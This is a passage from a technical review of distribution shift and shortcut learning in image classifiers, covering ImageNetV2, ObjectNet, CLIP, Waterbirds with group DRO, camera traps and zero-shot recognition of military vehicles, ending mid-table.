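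Gebru and colleagues also encountered the problem seen with the incomplete radar library. They added labelled Street View pictures of 85 of the car types to the sales photographs, then tested the network on Street View pictures of the other 85 types. It recognised 4.1% of these pictures, and they report that adding such partial labels generally made the missing types harder to recognise. As in Shaya's experiment, the network had probably learned not to choose the missing types for Street View pictures.

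To use features that the missing types share with the others, they also trained the network to name the make, model and body type, and to process pictures from the two sources in the same way. This raised accuracy on the missing types to 19.1%. Builders of a radar library could use the same idea, since a tank without steep-angle images still shares its hull or turret shape with other tanks.

### Traffic cameras in Brazil

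A more recent test shows that the loss can depend on the direction of the change. Silva, Remer and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark for Vehicle Attribute Classification in Cross-Domain Surveillance Scenarios*, combined seven Brazilian datasets totalling 84,835 pictures of vehicles. About two thirds came from fixed traffic cameras and the rest from more varied settings. Networks had to judge whether each picture showed the front or the rear of the vehicle, whether enough of the vehicle was visible to identify its make and model, and whether its colour was reliable.

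The table gives the accuracy of one network, EfficientNetV2. The figures in parentheses, calculated from the published class counts, show the accuracy of always giving the more common answer.

| Training pictures → test pictures | Front or rear | Enough visible | Colour reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven datasets → the same seven | 99.8% (69.0%) | 96.6% (88.3%) | 93.5% (60.5%) |
| Four datasets → the other three | 98.8% (87.4%) | 89.3% (79.6%) | 83.1% (60.7%) |
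| Traffic cameras → varied settings | 99.2% (54.3%) | 96.8% (97.6%) | 67.2% (50.8%) |
| Varied settings → traffic cameras | 79.2% (75.9%) | 86.9% (84.0%) | 76.3% (65.8%) |

Some of the accuracies are close to what a program would score by always giving the same answer. The network trained on traffic-camera images scored 96.8% at judging whether enough of the vehicle was visible in the varied pictures, but always answering "yes" would have scored 97.6%. In the last row, the network was barely better at telling front from rear than always answering "rear" would have been.

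That last failure is surprising, because telling front from rear was almost perfect when the training and test data were swapped. Silva and colleagues attribute the losses in general to differences in viewpoint, lighting and sensors. A shortcut may also have contributed, though the researchers didn't test for one. One of the varied datasets shows only fronts and another only rears, so for the pictures in these two, about a quarter of the total, a network could learn to answer by recognising the dataset.

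The second row comes closer to showing dataset bias alone, because the training and test pictures both came from a mix of traffic cameras and other settings. Accuracy on colour was still ten points lower than after training on all seven datasets, though the training set was also smaller.

### Rebuilding the ImageNet test set

In all these cases, the datasets differed visibly. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tried to eliminate such differences. They repeated ImageNet's original procedure to collect a new test set, ImageNetV2, with 10,000 pictures covering the same 1,000 categories. They took candidate pictures uploaded to Flickr in a similar period and paid online workers to confirm the labels with nearly the same instructions.

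Every model did worse on the second dataset, usually by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Recht and colleagues considered three explanations. The first was chance, which could account for only a point or two with 10,000 pictures. The second was that years of competition had produced models suited to the old test pictures in particular. If so, the newest models should have lost the most, but they lost slightly less than older ones, and the ranking hardly changed. The remaining explanation was that the new pictures differed from the old ones in some way.

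Recht and colleagues found that the two datasets differed in difficulty. At least ten workers looked at each candidate picture, and its selection frequency is the share of them who agreed that it showed the category. The researchers built three versions of the test set, all with correct labels.

| How they chose the new pictures | Average selection frequency | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the old test set | 73% | −11.8 points |
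| At least 70% of workers agreed | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The highest agreement in each category | 93% | +2.1 points |

The name ImageNetV2 usually refers to the first version. The old test set had a selection frequency of 71%, so by this measure the new one seemed no harder. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) showed in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that the new set was harder, because ten workers give only a rough measurement of selection frequency.

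They explain the error with coins. Suppose one pile holds rigged coins that always land heads and another holds fair coins. Someone flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that match the rigged ones. About one fair coin in 1,024 will land heads all ten times and be kept, though it could still land tails on the next flip. In the same way, Flickr's unfiltered pictures were mostly harder than ImageNet's, so a high score for a Flickr picture was more likely to be due to luck in which workers rated it than the same score for an ImageNet picture.

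In a simplified model, Engstrom and colleagues calculate what the matching produces with n workers per picture:

new test set = n / (n + α + β) × intended pictures + (α + β) / (n + α + β) × unfiltered pictures

The numbers α and β describe how selection frequency varies in the unfiltered pool. If both are 2 and there are ten workers, 10/14 (71%) of the pictures in the resulting set follow the intended distribution, and the other 29% are as hard as the unfiltered pool. With 40 workers, the 29% falls to 9%.

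Engstrom and colleagues then had 40 workers look at each picture again. On average, 85.2% of workers judged that an old picture matched its label, compared with 80.7% for a new one, so the new set was harder for people as well. After correcting for this, they estimated that only 3.6 points, give or take 1.5, of the 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained. The models still get just as many of the new pictures wrong, but most of the drop is now explained by the new test set being harder. These results give little reason to suspect that the models relied on a shortcut.

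### Chairs in unusual positions

For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) deliberately varied how objects appeared in pictures. They asked workers to photograph household objects at home and told them which room to use, how to turn the object and where to hold the camera. A chair might lie on its side or stand in a bathroom. The collection has 50,000 pictures of 313 kinds of object, 113 of which are also in ImageNet. On those 113, networks trained on ImageNet scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet's own pictures.

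The size of that drop suggests that the networks had relied on objects appearing in their usual place and position. Part of the drop has a simpler cause, which is that many of the pictures also contain other objects. Borji (2020) pointed this out in *ObjectNet Dataset* and found that networks did better when he cropped the pictures to the target object, though still much worse than on ImageNet.

### Accuracy on the line

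The stable ranking that Recht and colleagues found turned out to be common. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues compared many models on many pairs of datasets, including everyday objects, satellite pictures and wildlife photographs. For most pairs, a model's out-of-distribution accuracy rose predictably with its in-distribution accuracy. On a graph with one accuracy on each axis, the models lay close to a straight line. For ImageNetV2, Recht and colleagues give it as

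new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

The line is even straighter if both axes use the probit scale, which converts an accuracy into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve. On this scale, 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 98% becomes about 2.

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how this could arise. Suppose each picture has a difficulty, and the difficulties in a test set follow a normal curve with mean μ and variance σ². A classifier with skill s is right about a picture of difficulty τ with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ converts standard deviations back into a probability. Its accuracy over the whole test set is then

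accuracy = Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) )

If a second test set has a higher mean difficulty but the same variance in difficulty, every classifier's score drops by the same amount on the probit scale. Subtracting 0.34 from each original probit score fits the ImageNetV2 results well.

| Model | Old test set | ImageNetV2 | Old score less 0.34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet, the best model tested | 82.9% | 72.2% | 72.9% |
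| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 67.1% |
| AlexNet, from 2012 | 56.5% | 44.0% | 43.0% |
| Fisher vectors, an older method | 35.1% | 24.1% | 23.5% |

The fit is consistent with the finding that ImageNetV2 is mostly a harder test of the same ability. It doesn't prove the model right, though, and Recht and colleagues warn against treating the model as the true explanation.

If models usually lie on a line, a method that improves robustness should lift them above it. A model's effective robustness is its out-of-distribution accuracy minus the accuracy that the line predicts for it. A model that scores 75% on the old ImageNet test set should score 1.11 × 75 − 20.2 = 63% on the new one. If it scores 68%, its effective robustness is 5 points. A second model that scores 85% on the old set and 74% on the new one is more accurate on both, but its effective robustness is zero because the line predicts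 74%.

The pattern does not hold in some cases. Miller and colleagues found a much weaker relationship for tissue samples from different hospitals and for some kinds of artificial noise. The radar networks tested on ATRNet-STAR are another exception, since their ranking changed completely on new scenes. Shortcuts can explain such reversals. In the simple model, each classifier has only one skill, but two classifiers with the same in-distribution accuracy may depend on the background to very different degrees. In the woodland example, the rule with the higher in-distribution accuracy failed on the new source.

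Engineers can therefore choose models by in-distribution accuracy only if they have reason to think that the candidates don't differ in their reliance on a strong shortcut. Even then, in-distribution accuracy predicts only how the models will rank on the new source, and engineers need labelled pictures from that source to measure the drop in accuracy.

### Whether larger and more varied data solves the problem

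Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested many models in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* and found that special training methods rarely gave much effective robustness, meaning they rarely lifted a model much above the line. The main exception was training on far more data. Similarly, Zhou and colleagues report that methods for unseen sources often did no better than ordinary training once researchers used larger networks and tuned them carefully.

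The best-known evidence that scale helps comes from CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. They trained it to match 400 million web pictures with their captions. It can classify pictures zero-shot, which means it chooses the category whose name best fits a picture, without any training pictures for the task. They compared it with ResNet-101, a network trained on ImageNet that had the same accuracy as CLIP on that dataset.

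| Test pictures | ResNet-101 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 72.3% |

The line for ImageNetV2 predicts 64.4% accuracy for both models, so CLIP's effective robustness there is almost six points. On ObjectNet, which shows chairs and other objects in odd places, CLIP was ahead by 40 points.

Comparing CLIP with ResNet-101 needs some care, though, because ImageNet was itself a second dataset for CLIP. Unlike ResNet-101, CLIP had not learned ImageNet's regularities, so it had less accuracy to lose on other datasets. When Radford and colleagues trained a final layer for CLIP on ImageNet, its accuracy there rose by nine points, but its average accuracy on the other datasets fell slightly.

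Another objection is that few pictures are out of distribution for a model trained on so much of the web. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024) by training CLIP models on web pictures after removing drawings, paintings and the like. They found that much of CLIP's success with such pictures had come from seeing similar ones in training. This matters even to engineers who don't mind why a model works, because it means CLIP should be robust only on pictures roughly like those it was trained on.

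Experiments with smaller collections support the case for variety. Liu and He trained a separate network without labels on each of six collections, and another on an equal mixture of all six, using the same total number of pictures each time. The mixture gave the lowest average loss over the six collections (1.87, against 1.91 for the best single collection), but on each collection, the network trained on that collection alone did better than the mixture network. The Brazilian vehicle networks also did well when their training included all seven datasets, though the test pictures then no longer came from a new source.

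Size alone has done little to make datasets representative. The three that Liu and He began with contain over a billion pictures together, and a network can still identify which dataset a picture came from. This supports Geirhos and colleagues, who doubted that larger datasets would be free of systematic bias.

For everyday objects, large and varied training data is the most effective remedy anyone has measured, and it has greatly reduced the problem without removing it. It is harder to apply where pictures are scarce. SARATR-X, which did badly on new scenes, learned from 186,600 radar images, about two thousand times fewer pictures than CLIP, so its failure is weak evidence about what training on far more radar images could achieve. Tanks under netting or in thermal images are rare on the web, so CLIP's success with chairs is also a poor guide to how well the same approach would work on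 them.

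## Birds on the wrong background: training methods tested on a planted shortcut

When two collections of photographs differ in many ways, it is hard to measure how much of a drop in accuracy comes from the background. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a shortcut. The best-known example is Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures in which the background usually matches the type of bird. A network trained in the ordinary way classified about 97% of the pictures correctly on average, but only 60% of those with the hardest combination of bird and background. Several methods raise accuracy on that combination to about 90%. Most of them need someone to first identify the background as the problem, and methods of this kind have helped much less with photographs taken in new places.

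### Four combinations of bird and background

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, cut birds out of photographs from a standard collection and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (oceans and lakes) or forest. A network must classify each bird as a waterbird, such as a gull or a mallard, or a landbird. In the training set, 95% of each kind of bird appear on the matching background.

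| Group | Training images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% |

A classifier that used only the background would get about 95% of these images right but all the mismatched ones wrong. To expose this failure, the researchers score each of the four groups separately and report the lowest score, called worst-group accuracy. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water, so that even the rare groups have enough images to score.

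A fine-tuned ResNet-50, a standard network pretrained on photographs, averaged 97.3% accuracy when the groups were weighted by their shares of the training set, but its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. Waterbirds on land are so rare in the training set that getting 40% of them wrong would lower that average by only half a point.

The network classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land, so it had probably memorised many of these exceptions. When the researchers stopped training after one pass through the images, which left less time for memorising, worst-group accuracy was 6.7%.

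### Minimising the largest group loss

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all images, so the 56 waterbirds on land barely affect it. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

minimise over θ: max over g of L(g, θ)

Here θ is the network's weights and L(g, θ) is the average loss on group g. Suppose one network has a loss of 0.05 on the matching groups and 1.0 on the others, while a second has 0.15 on every group. The first is better under ordinary training, because its average loss is 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 1.0 ≈ 0.10 rather than 0.15. The second is better under group DRO, because its largest group loss is 0.15 rather than 1.0.

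Switching abruptly to the worst group at every step makes training unstable. Sagawa and colleagues instead give each group a priority q, starting at 1/4, and repeat four steps:

1. Pick one of the four groups at random, then an image from it.
2. Calculate the network's loss on that image.
3. Multiply the group's priority by e^(η × loss), where η is a small constant, then divide all four priorities by their sum so that they again add up to 1.
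4. Adjust the network's weights to reduce the loss on the image, multiplying the size of the adjustment by the group's priority.

Suppose η is 0.1 and the first image, a waterbird on land, has a loss of 2. Its group's priority rises from 0.25 to 0.25 × e^0.2 = 0.305. Dividing by the new sum, 1.055, gives 0.289 for this group and 0.237 for each of the others. If this group's loss stayed at 2 and the others' at 0.1, this group would have 94% of the total priority after 20 images from each group. In practice, its loss falls as the network learns from its images, and the priorities shift towards whichever group then has the highest loss.

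This procedure has little effect once the network has memorised the training set, because every group's loss is then close to zero. The researchers therefore added a strong penalty on large weights, which prevents a perfect fit. They also added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the number of images in the group, because networks memorise small groups more easily. With C = 2, the best value they found, this adds 0.27 to the loss of the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 to that of the largest group.

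| Training method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, standard settings | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Group DRO, standard settings | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Ordinary, strong penalty | 95.7% | 21.3% |
| Group DRO, strong penalty | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| Group DRO, strong penalty and C/√n | 93.7% | 90.5% |
| Equal weight for each group, tuned | 95.1% | 88.0% |
| Group DRO, tuned | 93.5% | 91.4% |

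The penalty had opposite effects on the two methods. A network that can't memorise the exceptions must make some errors, which ordinary training concentrates in the small groups and group DRO spreads across groups. Most of the gain came from treating the groups equally, since fixed equal weights reached 88.0%. Adjustable weights added another three points.

Group DRO needs a background label for every training image, but not for the images the network later classifies. The labels can be inexact. In a similar test on photographs of celebrities, the network had to recognise blond hair, and gender was the shortcut. Training with labels for lipstick and four irrelevant attributes, instead of gender, gave a worst-group accuracy of 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with gender labels and 37.8% after ordinary training.

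The tuning also depended on labels. Sagawa and colleagues chose their settings on a validation set in which each kind of bird appeared equally often on both backgrounds. They could build this set because they had made the pictures themselves. They warn that tuning would be harder with an ordinary validation set, which would share the bias of the training images.

### Retraining only the last layer

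A network could fail on waterbirds in a forest because it never learned what waterbirds look like, or because it learned this but gave the forest more weight. To tell these explanations apart, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, replaced the background with plain grey at test time and measured worst-group accuracy.

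| Training images | Tested with backgrounds | Tested on grey |
|---|---|---|
| 95% matching backgrounds | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% matching backgrounds | 38.4% | 94% |
| Birds on grey | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network learned the birds' features almost as well as one trained on images without backgrounds, even when every one of its own training images showed a bird on the matching background. It misclassified full pictures because its last layer gave the background too much weight.

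This layer takes the features that the rest of the network has extracted, multiplies each by a weight, and adds up the results. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the network's scores for a full picture were close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. The classifier in the woodland example combined shape and ground the same way.

Their remedy was to retrain only the network's last layer. They trained the network in the ordinary way, then replaced its last layer with a new one trained on validation images in which all four groups were equally common. They repeated the retraining with ten different selections of images and averaged the resulting weights. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%.

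This slightly exceeds group DRO's 91.4%, but the comparison favours last-layer retraining, which used the validation set for training. That set has more than twice as many waterbirds on land as the training set, and group DRO used it only for tuning. The result is still good evidence that much of the failure came from the last layer. *HSFM* (2026) describes a more recent training method based on the same explanation of the failure.

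Pretraining probably helped, because the network had been trained on many photographs before Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on pairs of small images, in which an easy handwritten digit was the shortcut and a harder image below it determined the label. When the digit predicted the label 95% or 99% of the time, a new last layer could still classify the harder image with high accuracy. It could not when the digit was a perfect predictor and the harder images were photographs of cars and trucks, because the network had never learned the features needed to tell them apart.

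### Camera traps in new places

The shortcut in Waterbirds is a single cue that researchers added on purpose. Camera traps, which photograph passing animals without a photographer choosing the picture, provide a more natural test. Each camera stays in one place, so its background hardly changes.

Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, trained a network on images from ten camera locations in the American Southwest. They tested it on images taken on other days at the same locations and on images from nine new locations with a similar mix of species.

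| Input | Error at known locations | Error at new locations |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Image cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |

Cropping out most of the background reduced the gap from 22 points to 11, so the background could account for at most about half of it. Its share may be smaller, since cropping also removes the need to find a small animal in a large picture. In Waterbirds, by contrast, removing the background brought the worst group to within two points of a network trained on birds alone. The camera traps also differ in lighting, viewing angle and type of flash, which change how the animal looks.

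More images from the same locations would not have closed the gap. Accuracy on cropped animals at new locations was 80.6% with a quarter of the training images, 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them. The researchers estimate that a species would need 10,000 training examples to reach the same error rate at new locations that it reached with 500 at known ones.

The ability to find an animal transferred to new locations much better than the ability to name it. Detectors had a mean average precision (mAP) of about 77 at known locations and 71 at new ones. This score runs from 0 to 100 and rewards finding objects and placing their boxes well. When the detectors could use the clearest image from each burst, they scored about 85 at both known and new locations. Beery, Morris and Yang (2019) therefore proposed, in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, using a general animal detector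 everywhere and training a classifier for each new region on a small set of labelled local images.

### Ordinary training against specialised methods

Group DRO did not help with new cameras. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of tests for natural distribution shifts, includes photographs of 182 species from camera traps, more than 200 of which are in the training set. The test uses macro F1, a score that combines how often a network is right when it names a species with how many of that species' pictures it finds, then averages over species so that rare ones count equally. Ordinary training scored 47.0 on pictures from known cameras and 31.0 on pictures from new ones. Group DRO, which treated each camera as a group, scored 23.9 on pictures from new cameras.

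This can happen because minimising the largest group loss protects against any change in the proportions of the training groups. That suits Waterbirds, where the test set contains the same four groups as the training set, but images from a new camera are not a mixture of images from the old ones. Group DRO did raise the worst group's score from 56.0% to 70.0% in another WILDS test, on detecting abusive comments, where the test groups were already in the training set.

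Other methods aim to learn features that work the same way everywhere. CORAL penalises differences between cameras in the average and spread of the features. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features for which the same last layer is best at every camera. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) used its test suite, DomainBed, to compare eight specialised methods, including these two, with ordinary training on seven datasets, including Beery's camera-trap images. The study tried 20 random choices of settings for each method in each test and trained 45,900 networks in total.

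| Method | WILDS, new cameras (macro F1) | DomainBed, new cameras | DomainBed, average of seven collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 31.0 | 47.2% | 67.0% |
| CORAL | 32.8 | 46.4% | 67.2% |
| Group DRO | 23.9 | 47.0% | 65.5% |
| IRM | 15.1 | 47.9% | 66.0% |

None of the eight methods beat the average of ordinary training by more than one point. With a larger network, strong augmentation and careful tuning, ordinary training also beat the best published results on four of the datasets. Some earlier papers did not say how they chose their settings, so they may have used test images to choose them.

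One of the seven collections contains handwritten digits with colour planted as a shortcut. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings using only images from the training sources, IRM scored 51.8% and ordinary training 52.0%. When they chose settings using images from the test source, IRM scored 70.2% and ordinary training 58.5%. IRM could reduce reliance on the shortcut, but finding the settings that did so required labelled images from the new source.

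Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz left open the possibility that specialised methods can help. Later work has revised the explanation for these failures, but they are still difficult to fix. Kirichenko and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Rosenfeld and others, which found that ordinary training also learns good features for new sources. Retraining the last layer on images from the new source gave strong results, though an engineer still has to obtain and label those images. Researchers also still test on camera-trap images, and *WildIng* (2026) pairs Beery's images with others from the African savanna to study changes of region.

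### Animals in unusual places

Models trained on web pictures and captions also use backgrounds, even though no one planted the shortcut. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) tested CLIP zero-shot on Waterbirds, and CLIP recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water and 70.1% of those on land. *Spurious Feature Eraser* (2024) describes a similar test with spiders and crabs, in which CLIP correctly identified only 42% of the spiders on beaches, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

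In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (2024), Wang, Lin and colleagues looked for such failures in unaltered photographs. They collected animal pictures from the nature website iNaturalist and labelled the backgrounds by hand. They kept the 45 species for which one CLIP model's accuracy differed clearly between its best and worst backgrounds. That model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% on grass. It recognised 87.8% of vultures against the sky and 41.8% in trees.

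All 21 CLIP models tested were 9.4 to 30.2 points less accurate on the unusual backgrounds. The model used to choose the pictures had the largest drop, but the others still lost up to 24.2 points. Larger networks generally lost less. Adding training pictures helped little, and filtering them carefully helped more. One type of network lost 17.6 points after training on 400 million loosely filtered pictures, 16.0 after two billion, and 9.4 after one billion better filtered ones. Part of this improvement comes from the network's higher accuracy on both backgrounds, because the same shift lowers accuracy by fewer points when accuracy is near 100%. On the probit scale, which adjusts for this, the three drops are 0.53, 0.50 and 0.40.

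Wang and colleagues also report that networks trained on ImageNet lost less accuracy than CLIP models on these photographs. This is weak evidence that ImageNet networks are more robust in general, since the researchers chose the photographs to expose CLIP's failures. Many earlier tests had the opposite bias, because their makers designed them around the weaknesses of ImageNet networks.

Researchers also disagree about how much of the drop comes from the background. The animal looks different too, since a flamingo in the sky is flying and one in water is usually standing. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) used heatmaps to classify the errors of one CLIP model on Wang's photographs. The model misclassified 32.1% of the pictures with common backgrounds and 46.6% of those with unusual ones. They attributed only 6.2% of the errors in the first group and 7.3% in the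 second to the background. By that count, the model made background errors on 2.0% of all pictures in the first group and 3.4% in the second, which explains about a tenth of the gap in error rates.

That figure is probably too low. The method counts an error as background-driven if the heatmap for the wrong answer lies mainly on the background. If the model calls a polar bear on grass a brown bear, the heatmap could lie on the bear even if the grass caused the error.

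The background had a larger effect in Agarwal and colleagues' own controlled test. They used an image-editing model to place objects from 33 ImageNet categories on 20 new backgrounds, and the same CLIP model's accuracy fell by an average of 24 points. The drop ranged from almost nothing for some categories to more than 50 points for others. The editing may also have altered the objects, which could account for some of the loss. When the researchers also made the objects smaller, leaving the model less evidence from the object itself, accuracy fell from 52.2% to 25.0%, and the share of errors they attributed to the background rose from 15.6% to 33.9%.

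### Which methods need the shortcut named in advance

On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy has hardly risen since 2022. The methods differ more in what someone has to know about the shortcut beforehand.

| Method | What someone must supply | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Nothing | 74.9% |
| Superclass guidance (2025) | The broader category the classes share | 85.6% |
| Just Train Twice | Background labels for validation images, to choose settings | 86.7% |
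| Training on a balanced subset | Background labels for all training images | 89.1% |
| Group DRO | Background labels for all training images | 91.4% |
| Generated backgrounds with group DRO (2026) | The knowledge that the background is the shortcut, and a group for each image | 92.5% |
| Last-layer retraining | Background labels for validation images, to train the last layer | 92.9% |

The figures for 2025 and 2026 come from *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) and *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026), and the others from Kirichenko and colleagues. Small differences mean little, since even ordinary training has scored from 60% to 75% depending on its settings. Only 56 training images show waterbirds on land, so a balanced subset with equal groups can hold at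 most 224 of the 4,795 images. A network trained on that subset did far better in its worst group than one trained on all the images.

Just Train Twice trains one network, uses it to find the difficult images, and gives those more weight when training a second. Neither step needs group labels, but its designers chose the settings by worst-group accuracy on validation images labelled by group. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) therefore lists it among the methods that need such labels, along with last-layer retraining. Of the eight methods that paper uses for comparison, only ordinary training and two that search for groups automatically need none.

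Two other recent methods replace the labels with a description of the shortcut, so they would not remove a shortcut that nobody had thought of. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) gives training images new backgrounds, much as Geng and colleagues pasted new clutter around radar images of vehicles. In *From Weights to Concepts* (2026), a language model rates 4,096 internal components of a CLIP model by how closely they relate to "background" or "location", and the researchers switch off those that score at least 3 out of 5.

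Superclass guidance comes closest to handling an unknown shortcut. It uses the fact that both classes are birds and needs no background labels, and it still reached 83.0% when the training set had no mismatched images. Ordinary training in the same situation scored 38.4% in Kirichenko and colleagues' test. But a broad category can direct a network only to the object, so it would not help with a shortcut on the object itself, such as the paint on one army's tanks.

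Another approach is to search a trained model for shortcuts and identify them. *From What to How* (2025) automatically flagged internal components of CLIP that contributed unexpectedly strongly to confident answers, and people then inspected what each one responded to. They found more than 220 failures, including misleading visual cues, writing in the picture and words with two meanings. The method depends on people recognising the cue, which is hard for the compression traces that Stojnić and colleagues planted. Measuring accuracy separately for each terrain would not expose such a trace either, because a network that recognised only the compression could still have nearly perfect worst-group accuracy.

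## Photographs of 18 military vehicle types: battlefield video, weather and camouflage

CLIP and similar models can also name military vehicles, which are much rarer on the web than birds or chairs. Researchers at TNO, the Dutch organisation for applied scientific research, tested such models on photographs of 18 vehicle types with simulated snow and rain, and on video from Ukraine. One model named 88% of the vehicles correctly in one video and 45% in another. In a third TNO study, a detector trained on ordinary photographs scored 30 points lower on camouflaged vehicles. It regained less than half of those points after training on photographs to which an AI image editor had added camouflage.

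### How CLIP matches pictures to words

CLIP consists of two networks, one that converts a picture into a list of numbers and one that converts text into a list of the same length. Radford and colleagues trained them together on batches of 32,768 pictures with their captions. For each batch, the training program compares every picture with every caption, which makes about a billion pairs, of which only 32,768 are correct. It measures each pair by cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The loss is cross-entropy, applied both to choosing the right caption for each picture and to choosing the right picture for each caption.

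An engineer can classify vehicles without training pictures by writing a short description of each type, such as "an image of a T-72, a type of vehicle". The text network converts the descriptions, and the model chooses the one most similar to the picture. To get probabilities, the program multiplies each similarity by a number learned in training, which can't exceed 100, and then applies the exponential function. A tiny difference in similarity can therefore produce a confident answer. If the learned number is 100 and a picture has a similarity of 0.28 to the T-72 and 0.26 to the T-62, the scores are 28 and 26. The odds in favor of the T-72 are then e² ≈ 7.4 to one, which is a probability of 88%.

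A zero-shot model can't learn shortcuts from the engineer's own photographs, but it can still use those it learned from the web, as CLIP did when it used snow to recognize polar bears.

The wording of the descriptions also matters. In *Zero-Shot Multimodal Deep Learning Models for Military Vehicle Detection* (Rösch, Deuser and colleagues, 2023), a team at the Bundeswehr University in Munich used CLIP to separate military vehicles from civilian vehicles and from pictures without vehicles. The F1 score for military vehicles, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.91 with only the words "military vehicle", 0.94 with a full sentence and 0.99 with an average of five descriptions. The last figure is slightly inflated because the team chose the wording using the same pictures. Removing the colour from the pictures hardly changed the scores, so the model was not relying only on green and brown.

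On five videos with military vehicles, the F1 score ranged from 0.65 to 1.00. The lowest score occurred because CLIP's standard preparation step keeps only the central square of each frame, and the vehicles in that video were often at the edge. When Rösch and colleagues shrank the whole frame instead, the score rose to 0.87. Distinguishing a military vehicle from a car is much easier than distinguishing a T-72 from a T-90, the kind of task TNO set.

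### An earlier US Army test

Before CLIP, the US Army Research Laboratory tested an ordinary ImageNet classifier on tanks in different surroundings. In *Developing Scene Understanding Neural Software for Realistic Autonomous Outdoor Missions*, Tunick and Meyers (2017) trained AlexNet on ImageNet, which has a category for tanks. They then collected 114 pictures of six kinds of surroundings, including six pictures of each kind without a tank.

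| Surroundings | Pictures with a tank | Tanks recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Grass field | 12 | 11 |
| Desert | 24 | 16 |
| Beach | 10 | 6 |
| City | 10 | 6 |
| Snow | 10 | 2 |
| Forest | 12 | 2 |

The network recognised 43 of the 78 tanks, but only 4 of the 22 in snow or forest. It gave "tank" a probability of only 1.2% for a tank under dark clouds, and its best guess for one in rain and mud was "valley". The unusual backgrounds may have caused these failures, or snow and branches may have hidden part of the tank. These explanations can't be separated, because the photographs for each setting showed different tanks. The network also ranked its top answers differently for two slightly different crops of the same forest photograph.

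### Simulated snow, rain and bars

TNO's first study, *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (Van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues, 2025), covered parts of the same photographs instead of comparing different ones. The researchers collected about 50 public photographs of each of 18 vehicle types. Five were tanks (T-62, T-72, T-90, Leopard 2 and M1A2), and the others included troop carriers, scout cars, self-propelled guns and a truck. They used 16 photographs of each type for training, 4 for validation and the rest for testing.

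The researchers covered parts of the test photographs with grey in five patterns. Simulated snow consisted of dots one to three pixels wide, and simulated rain of short, nearly vertical streaks. The other patterns were six vertical bars, randomly chosen cells of a 10-by-10 grid, and a single block that extended from the left. Each pattern covered from 0% to 100% of the picture in steps of 5%.

To summarise the 21 resulting accuracies in one number, they used the normalised area under the curve (NAUC):

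NAUC = (1 / A₀) × (1 / 20) × Σ (Aᵢ + Aᵢ₊₁) / 2

A₀ is the accuracy on clear pictures, and Aᵢ is the accuracy with i × 5% of the picture covered. The sum runs from i = 0 to 19. The formula averages accuracy across all levels of covering and divides the result by A₀, so the NAUC is the average accuracy as a share of the clear accuracy. If accuracy falls in a straight line from 80% to 0, the average is 40% and the NAUC is 50%. A model whose accuracy falls in a straight line from 20% to 0 also has an NAUC of 50%.

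The NAUC therefore measures how steadily a model performs rather than how accurately. A program that answered "T-72" to every picture would be right about 5.6% of the time at every level of snow, and its NAUC would be 100%. Multiplying the NAUC by the clear accuracy undoes the division. The last column below gives the product for the nine zero-shot models, which are three of the original CLIP models and three each from CLIPA and PE-Core, two later families trained on improved data.

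| Model | Accuracy on clear pictures | NAUC in snow | Average accuracy across snow levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP RN50x4 | 34.8% | 38.2% | 13.3% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 31.0% | 50.2% | 15.6% |
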